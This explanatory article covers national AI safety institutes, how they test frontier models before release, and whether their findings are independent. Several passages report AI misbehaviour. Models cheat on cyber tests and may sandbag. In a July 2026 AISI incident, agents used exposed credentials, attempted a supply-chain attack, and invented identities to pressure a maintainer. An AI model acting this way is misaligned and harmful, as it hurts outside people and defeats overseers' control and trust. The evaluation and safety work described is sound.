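# Are national AI safety institutes' evaluations independent evidence in decisions to release frontier AI models across borders?

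## What are national AI safety institutes, and what would make their evaluations independent?

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their developers release them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and the European Union and several countries have since set up similar bodies. An institute's findings may reach the developer, the institute's own government, allied governments and, in part, the public. How far any of them should rely on the findings depends on whether the findings are independent, which can mean at least three different things.

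### What the institutes test

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set of models that qualify changes quickly. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its policy paper on the British institute, the UK government acknowledged that people dispute the term and described the frontier as "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI".

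In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers examine a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before customers can use it. They might test whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon, can carry out a cyber-attack, or deceives the people supervising it. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do with tools, prompts and repeated attempts. A model that fails a hacking exercise on its first try may succeed on its twentieth with better software, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped early. In 2023, the UK government listed this problem as a research subject for its new institute.

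Safeguards are measures meant to stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block any that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak is far more serious than one that works for a single question, because it allows a wide range of harmful uses. Testers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model or its safeguards fail. When developers release a model, they usually report the tests and safeguards in a document called a system card.

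Before release, an outside tester can do almost none of this without the developer's permission, because the developer holds the only copies of the model. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its parameters. The American institute assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. But open-weight models trail the frontier. The British institute, the AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that tested only models it could download would therefore be about half a year behind the frontier, at least in cyber abilities, so it needs the companies' cooperation to test the newest models before release.

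### Two institutes and their five names

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team formed in spring 2023. On 2 November that year, the government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute, with leading AI companies and several other countries as partners, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister. It now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests.

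On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that bias and freedom of speech would not be among its concerns. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

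The founding paper, however, had named societal impacts, including biased outputs and discrimination, as one of four priorities for testing, so a subject did leave the remit. Still, the change was smaller than the name suggests. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and the institute has since published research on how chatbots persuade people. Critics paid more attention to the institute's new partners. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) pointed to the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI.

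The American institute is almost exactly as old as the British one. Days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced that it would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (US Department of Commerce, 2023), tasked the institute with developing testing standards, evaluating the most advanced models and working with its British counterpart.

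Under President Trump the name changed twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also became the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

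Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Both are partly right, because the centre still tests models but its other duties have changed. For readers outside the United States, the duty to resist foreign regulation is probably the most important part of the statement, because it makes the centre that tests American models also their advocate abroad.

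The latest name change is less significant. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term by reference to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in American law. The duties listed on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

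Other governments have followed the British and American example. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count ten member institutes in the international network through which these bodies run joint tests, including Kenya's and Singapore's institutes and the European Union's AI Office.

### What "independent" can mean

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. They add that evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over the years. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint exercise in 2025, but there is no record that it ran the models itself.

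The definition works well for an evaluator's relations with companies and suppliers. It covers relations with ministers less fully, and it leaves open whether two free and well-equipped evaluators might make the same mistake. These are separate kinds of independence, and in ordinary life one can fail while the others hold.

An evaluator has organisational independence from the developer when it is free from control or pressure by the company whose product it is testing. A couple might buy a house relying on a damp survey that the seller arranged. The surveyor takes no orders from politicians, and she made her own measurements, so her report adds to what the couple's builder has told them. But she isn't independent of the seller, who chose her, paid her and kept the cellar locked.

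No developer pays AISI for a verdict in that way, and the UK government promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Under the same founding paper, though, the institute's research depended on access that companies had pledged voluntarily, and the government looked forward to borrowing staff from them. On the day it renamed the institute in 2025, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to explore the use of AI in public services. These ties give the institute and its parent department something to lose if relations with the companies worsen, though they don't show that a company has ever distorted a finding. The problem extends well beyond government testers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that frontier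 companies largely control what testers assess, who tests, what the public learns and how people interpret the results.

An evaluator can lack organisational independence from its political superiors even when it is independent in other ways. Suppose a town's food inspector has no obligations to the restaurants she visits, takes her own swabs, and sends them to a laboratory that no other inspector uses. Her boss is the mayor, who has let her know that he wants no closures before the summer festival.

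Both institutes answer to politicians. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, open or closed. The instruction was sensible, but it showed that a minister can set the institute's programme. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance regimes, counts two shifts in AISI's mandate within 15 months and notes that its independence has been questioned during parliamentary scrutiny. The study nevertheless rates the institute's accountability as adequate, because it publishes reports and gives away its testing software, which makes interference harder to hide. Political control is more direct in Washington. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

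Evidential independence is the degree to which one evaluator's errors are unrelated to another's, so that a second result adds information to the first. Suppose a patient gets a second opinion that matches the first. Both doctors are honest, neither earns anything from the treatment, and no official is pressuring them. But both relied on the same blood sample, which a nurse had mislabeled, so their agreement is almost no evidence that the blood was the patient's.

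Even if nobody pressures them, two institutes will tend to miss the same things if they borrow each other's test questions, run them on the same software and see the same early version of a model for the same few days. AISI's free testing software can strengthen one kind of independence while weakening another, because it lets outsiders check the institute's work but passes on whatever faults it has to any foreign tester who adopts it. A developer's own red team has no organisational independence, yet it may catch what a government institute missed because it works differently and knows the model better.

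### A finding is not a decision

A finding can be independent in all of these senses and still have no effect on a release. Suppose AISI discovers a universal jailbreak a week before a launch. The developer might repair the safeguards, delay the release, offer the model to a few vetted customers first, or launch on schedule and describe the problem in the system card. The same finding has a different decision weight in each case. Decision weight is how far a finding can change whether, when, where or with what safeguards a developer releases a model.

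The British institute was deliberately set up to evaluate models without deciding whether to release them. The UK government said that the institute's evaluations would not be pass/fail tests or aim to declare any system safe, and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its job was to inform the companies and ministers who do decide. There are good reasons for this separation, because the science of testing is young and a body that issues certificates acquires an interest in defending them. The drawback is that those who receive a sound warning can choose how much weight to give it.

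A hasty or one-sided finding may also carry great weight if a government wants to block a model and has the power to do so. So we cannot infer that an institute's report was independent because it changed a release, or that it was weak because a developer ignored it.

### Why borders complicate the matter

A developer usually releases an online model in many countries at once, but it answers mainly to the government of the country where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. For most frontier models, that country is the United States. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 encouraged developers to give the American government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release; earlier drafts had asked for 90. People in Britain or Kenya will use the same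 models and face many of the same dangers, but their governments have to negotiate for any early access they get.

A government without its own tests can use another country's. In 2023 the UK government undertook to share AISI's results with other countries where developers would deploy the models, wherever it could do so safely and appropriately. Full mutual recognition would go further, because one country would accept another's test results in place of its own. In either case, an official who receives a foreign report has to ask not only whether the developer influenced the testers, as the official who commissioned it would, but also whether the foreign government did. If the report comes from CAISI, she knows that the centre has a duty to argue against the kind of regulation she may be considering.

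She also has to ask whether the result applies at home. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not carry over automatically to a different jurisdiction or population of users, because a system's risks change with its setting. For instance, safeguards that work on requests in English might not work on requests in Kiswahili.

Observers draw opposite conclusions from these arrangements. Some consider the institutes the most credible outside check available, because they do not depend on developers' fees, can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and, as *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggested, can use their government status to negotiate access to leading models. The alternatives look weaker. Under the voluntary pact that American technology companies signed in September 2026, firms can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private,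 according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

The other view is that the institutes depend on developers and on their own governments, because companies decide how much of an unreleased model the institutes see, and ministers can rename them, redirect them or move their staff. A foreign regulator who uses their reports would then be relying on both a company's goodwill and another country's politics.

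## How does a government institute test a model before release?

An institute first agrees access with the developer and receives some version of the model. It then measures the model's dangerous abilities, attacks its safeguards, reports to the developer and publishes part of what it found. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, describes the British procedure. Models have changed a lot since then, but AISI's 2026 reports on individual models follow many of the same steps. The developer has the most influence at the start, when it decides what to hand over, and the least while the institute runs its tests.

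### Getting access

Both institutes get unreleased models by agreement with the companies. NIST lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the American centre's tasks. *Updates on AISI's work*, the British AI Security Institute's running list of its publications, includes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft that began in May 2026. AISI promises staff "priority access to top models" on its recruitment page.

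A company can therefore decide whether to take part, which model to offer and when. AISI chooses which risks to test for, and it regards this freedom as one of the main advantages of an outside tester. It aims to test models likely to match or beat the current best, using training compute as a rough guide. Before release, however, the developer knows far better than anyone else whether a model qualifies.

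In 2024 AISI outlined a more thorough scheme, with tests at intervals throughout a model's life. Testers might examine a model during training, when it outperformed the previous best model, and again after release if the developer gave it web search or another new tool. This would require companies to tell the institute much more about unfinished work.

### Which version, and for how long

AISI asks for two versions of a model. One is the version customers will get, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. The other is a "helpful only" version, which tries to do whatever the user wants. Testers need the second version because when a model refuses to write attack software, for example, they can't tell whether it is able to. A criminal with a good jailbreak could get past the refusal and use any ability the model has.

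AISI also wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow task. It asks to talk to the company's own testers, who know how to get good work out of the model, and to see the company's internal test results. The developer can grant or withhold each of these. An institute that learns from the developer how to prompt a model, and then checks its scores against the developer's, may pick up the developer's blind spots, which would make its findings less independent as evidence.

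In 2024, the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing as its ideal end state. Light tests run automatically and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another one to two weeks on a standard round, refining the prompts, devising new attacks and reading individual successes and failures. A large jump in ability calls for an elevated round, with full red-teaming by experts and perhaps experiments on human volunteers, which can take several more weeks.

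At least one important test in 2026 had to fit into four days. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI tried a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its most difficult hacking exercise from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. Four days were enough because the model's successful attempts took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Extra computers let testers make more attempts at once, but they don't shorten any one attempt. If a launch date leaves four days for testing, an exercise that takes a model a week has to be dropped or cut short, and it will probably be one of the hardest.

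If an institute has little time before release, it can do most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" version that closely resembles the final model. AISI was considering this in 2024, but it didn't yet know how to define "closely".

### Measuring dangerous abilities

Once the institute has the model, it is much freer. AISI designs its tests before the model arrives. It writes down the tasks, the scoring rules, the comparisons it will make and the kind of claims it expects to report, and its research directors and outside advisers review the plan. AISI compares this to preregistration, in which scientists publish their plan before collecting data. Planning ahead saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for anyone inside or outside the institute to change the standard after seeing the scores.

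For chemistry and biology, the quickest test is a long set of open-ended questions. A second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) checks those marks against human experts' scores. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone carry out a large-scale attack, so testers set harmless tasks that need similar skills and must then show that these are good substitutes. AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated scores alone. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search, give better evidence. But they are slow and need careful design, so AISI can't run one for every ability that concerns it.

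Some newer biology tests do not involve human novices. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool gives less protection than its developer might suppose.

To test autonomy, researchers turn the model into an agent by giving it software tools and a long task to finish unsupervised. One AISI test suite, RepliBench, covers the abilities a model would need to make working copies of itself. Another set, which AISI updated in April 2026, tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Unlike most of the other tests, which measure what a model can do when instructed, the sabotage tests measure what it tends to do when it has the chance.

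The cyber tests are the best documented. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can check the flag, so scoring doesn't require human judgement. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete many such steps in sequence and recover when one fails.

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, its own software framework, which handles the steps most evaluations share, such as sending prompts to the model, connecting it to tools, running multi-turn conversations and marking the results. AISI released Inspect as open-source software in April 2024 and has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a program for searching records of what agents did, and a kit for building sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. The AI Security Institute's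 *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that running evaluations without such protection could put critical systems at risk. AISI designed Inspect for other evaluators to use too, and METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has moved its own tests onto it. A common framework lets one group rerun another's test without rebuilding it, provided the developer gives both groups access to the model.

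### Attacking the safeguards

To test safeguards, testers use the version of the model that customers will get, with its protections on, and try to obtain dangerous help from it. When the AI Security Institute published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025, it expected this work to become more important as models grew more capable. If a model can help someone build a weapon, its safeguards are the main protection against members of the public using it to do so.

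In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It also has a team that probes frontier companies' internal monitoring systems.

Such attacks are easier when the developer tells testers more about its safeguards. Testers who know what each classifier screens for can go straight to the gaps between classifiers. Without that information, they have to work out the design first and may run out of time. AISI therefore asks developers to describe both the safeguards already in place and those they plan to add before launch.

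A developer may still be changing its safeguards after the testers have finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relayed OpenAI's statement that AISI had tested a pre-deployment version and that the company had then launched the model with tighter limits on high-risk cyber help. The change may well have made the model safer, but AISI ran its November hacking test with the cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show whether the new limits hold.

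### Drawing out the most a model can do

Elicitation is part of all this work. Besides varying the prompts and tools, testers train the model further on similar tasks and get round its safeguards if the developer hasn't removed them. If they tune their prompts on the same exercises that they later score, the model will look more capable than it is, so AISI uses separate exercises for tuning and scoring. In 2024 it admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a well-motivated attacker could.

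Test results depend heavily on how much text a model is allowed to process. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and because every token costs money, evaluators usually cap the number a model may use on one attempt. In 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that raising the cap changes a model's measured ability and even how fast frontier models appear to be improving.

A tight cap makes scores too low, but cheating can make them too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that reaches the flag through a flaw in the test hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure. Researchers can't detect this from the score alone, so they have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. AISI also worries that models might deliberately do badly, and in 2025 it tested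 ten methods of detecting this.

### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on the model's hacking abilities the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The first part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones, and averaged the results over five runs. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

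The second part used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

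Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts at the full budget, so these are fair comparisons. Four older models had only five attempts, and two others had to stop at 10 million tokens, which makes the lower part of the ranking less certain. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% at the usual 95% confidence level.

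AISI acknowledged that the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and that the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model's performance was still rising when it reached the token limit. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial control systems. But it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial ones. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

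AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, a copy saved later in its development. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, this copy completed The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten. That result alone is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally able models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer copy also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, so it was probably better. Anthropic had rolled out this newer copy to its partners, so anyone who relied on AISI's first result would have underestimated the model those partners were using, even though the test was not at fault.

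In the same report the AI Security Institute (AISI) predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders did not leave a weak route for the model to find, as they had in earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A successful attempt by the newer model typically cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

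Zero Energy had automatic security controls but still no security team to notice an intruder and respond, and it was smaller than most company networks. Thesis9 explains that a misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately next time.

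### Who sees the results

AISI wants to report its findings to the developer before launch, while there is still time to repair a safeguard. It also shares them with national security officials and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

The public learns less, and later. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, but its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, gave aggregated results, as the trade association techUK noted in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI has published more about individual models in 2026, but the Zero Energy results appeared on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, too late for outside experts to debate them before the release.

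Testers have good reasons to keep some details private. A full account of how they defeated a safeguard would show others how to do it. And if test questions leak into companies' training data, high scores are no longer reliable evidence of what the models can do. AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests as they run, and it doesn't aim to reveal its full methods even to them.

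The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s account of its procedure describes how research directors and advisers check a draft report, but it doesn't explain who can block publication. Since AISI is part of a government department, a minister presumably could. A developer could also try to make confidentiality a condition of access to its model. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if either had happened, because they wouldn't know the report existed.

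By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the US centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cited two former government officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring the centre more prominence and money.

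The centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so secrecy rules don't obviously explain why it stopped publishing. A foreign regulator can't use the centre's recent findings unless US officials choose to share them.

### When the tests reached real people

In late July 2026, a test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) caused a security incident. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. AISI had disabled some safety filters and given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

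In the worst case, Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people's systems rely on. The agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) recounts that it also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

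In its own account of its models' role, OpenAI (2026) reported that AISI had identified 19 separate events, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it briefly made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the set-up didn't work. OpenAI also reported that AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits, but hadn't explicitly told them what they could and couldn't do on the internet.

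AISI contained the activity within about an hour of finding it, but the evaluation had started on 25 July, so some agents may have been misbehaving for up to three days before anyone noticed. Its earlier work had given the institute reason to be careful. In March it had published a test of whether agents can break out of sandboxes, and in April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and worked out some of its recent research activity. Its paper on cheating came out four days before the evaluation began.

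After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations in real time, and reassess how it designs evaluations and the environments in which they run. It made these changes with support from the NCSC. On 1 October, the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation activity could resume and described the changes as a first phase. Other work had continued during the pause. On 28 September, for instance, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But for about two months, no developer preparing a launch could have had its model put through AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations.

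These incidents clearly damaged AISI's record of containing dangerous software. They are weaker evidence that its measurements are wrong, because an evaluator can lose control of an agent and still record accurately what the agent did. But poor containment can also affect the measurements, since an agent that gets onto the internet may find help there that the testers didn't intend. The Zero Energy misconfiguration also shows that AISI was still making mistakes in setting up its tests in November. However, we know about both errors because AISI published them despite the risk to its reputation, the first within a week of discovering it.

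Private testers have had similar trouble. OpenAI disclosed on the same day that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and that a model had broken into a real website that it treated as part of the exercise. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in October in which agents from an evaluation by the firm Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff.

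Sealing the agents off completely would prevent this, but some security experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) argued that isolation makes it harder to learn what models can really do. AISI kept the internet off throughout the Zero Energy test, so the models lacked a resource that real attackers have. But the misconfiguration gave them another resource that real attackers would have had to work for, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

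After the incident, OpenAI announced that it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it agrees the scope of tests with them. This is a reasonable response, but it also gives the company more say over the conditions under which an institute tests its models, which may shift some control back to developers.

### What a result means

Neither institute declares a model safe to release. This was a founding principle of the AI Security Institute, which still held to it in 2024, when it wrote that evaluations couldn't yet serve as certification. Its recent reports are just as cautious. It asked readers to treat the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than the test had shown. NIST's list of duties for the American centre doesn't include approving or certifying models.

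If test results show only a lower bound on what a model can do, they are better evidence of danger than of safety. A model that fails every test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon may be harmless, or the testers may have had only four days, poor prompts and an early version. A minister could reasonably ask for a delay if the tests found a dangerous capability, but she couldn't treat their failure to find one as permission to release the model.

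Test results would be easier to act on if everyone agreed on thresholds beforehand. In 2024 AISI began work on capability thresholds, specific abilities that would indicate a severe risk and should trigger action. It hoped to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. In its report on Zero Energy two years later, AISI compared its own measurements with a threshold that OpenAI had set. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

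## Does any government have to act on what an institute finds?

OpenAI set the threshold against which AISI compared its Zero Energy result and decided what to do about crossing it. Neither British nor American law required the company to change its launch or either government to step in. The European Union has gone further by giving the European Commission the power, since 2 August 2026, to make developers restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The Commission doesn't have to use that power, whatever a safety institute finds.

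The positions in early December 2026 were as follows:

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state compel access to a model? | No | Not under the June 2026 executive order | Yes, once the model is on the EU market; less clearly before |
| Must the state test? | No | No | No, but developers of the most capable models must |
| Can it block or restrict a release? | It has no power designed for this | Not under the order, but it has used export controls | Yes |
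| Does an institute's finding trigger anything? | No | No | Nothing automatic, though an expert panel's alert can lead to an evaluation |

### The United Kingdom

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, and it says it doesn't seek to impose requirements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations, but warns that its access to models has been under threat.

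In July 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The medicines regulator might then deal with a diagnostic tool, and the financial regulator with a program that approves loans. This approach works less well for a frontier model, which has thousands of uses and may be dangerous before any regulated business has adopted it.

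In September 2026 the US government asked for new models to be kept from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the British government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's early access, and that the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So even a developer that wants to cooperate with AISI may not feel free to do so.

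A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the British system. They included the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment. The report also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Legal force would matter most in those cases, because a developer that agrees with a finding has its own reasons to act on it.

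A dedicated British AI bill remains only a proposal. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He thought no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. Business Quarter reported the same month that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

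Some new powers may come by another route, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The bill was already in the House of Lords when Narayan said that the government might strengthen it against AI risks. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers had also been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October.

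Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes that amendment as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. On Smith's reading, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model.

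Both accounts could be right, since investigating an incident may require powers of inspection. The scope of the powers will depend on secondary legislation, and the government has promised to consult industry on it. The powers would be an awkward basis for pre-deployment evaluation, because no energy company depends on a model before its release. The government might avoid this problem if it could treat a developer as a critical supplier because of its earlier models.

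### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a two-part scheme.

First, they had to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber abilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Second, they had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that will get the model early.

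The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The director of the NSA, America's signals intelligence service, decides which models are covered. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA helps to protect civilian networks, and its tasks include helping local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get access to AI tools for defence.

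The order doesn't mention CAISI. It only directs the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft would have had them consult NIST's director directly. The final version therefore put a cabinet member between NIST and the process it was advising.

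The law firm Ropes & Gray called the NSA's leading role a significant institutional choice because it puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, in charge of evaluating commercial AI. Since the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether a model will qualify, and the public can't comment on the threshold as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Foreign governments also can't judge how good the tests are, and their companies may hesitate to send an unreleased model to a US intelligence agency.

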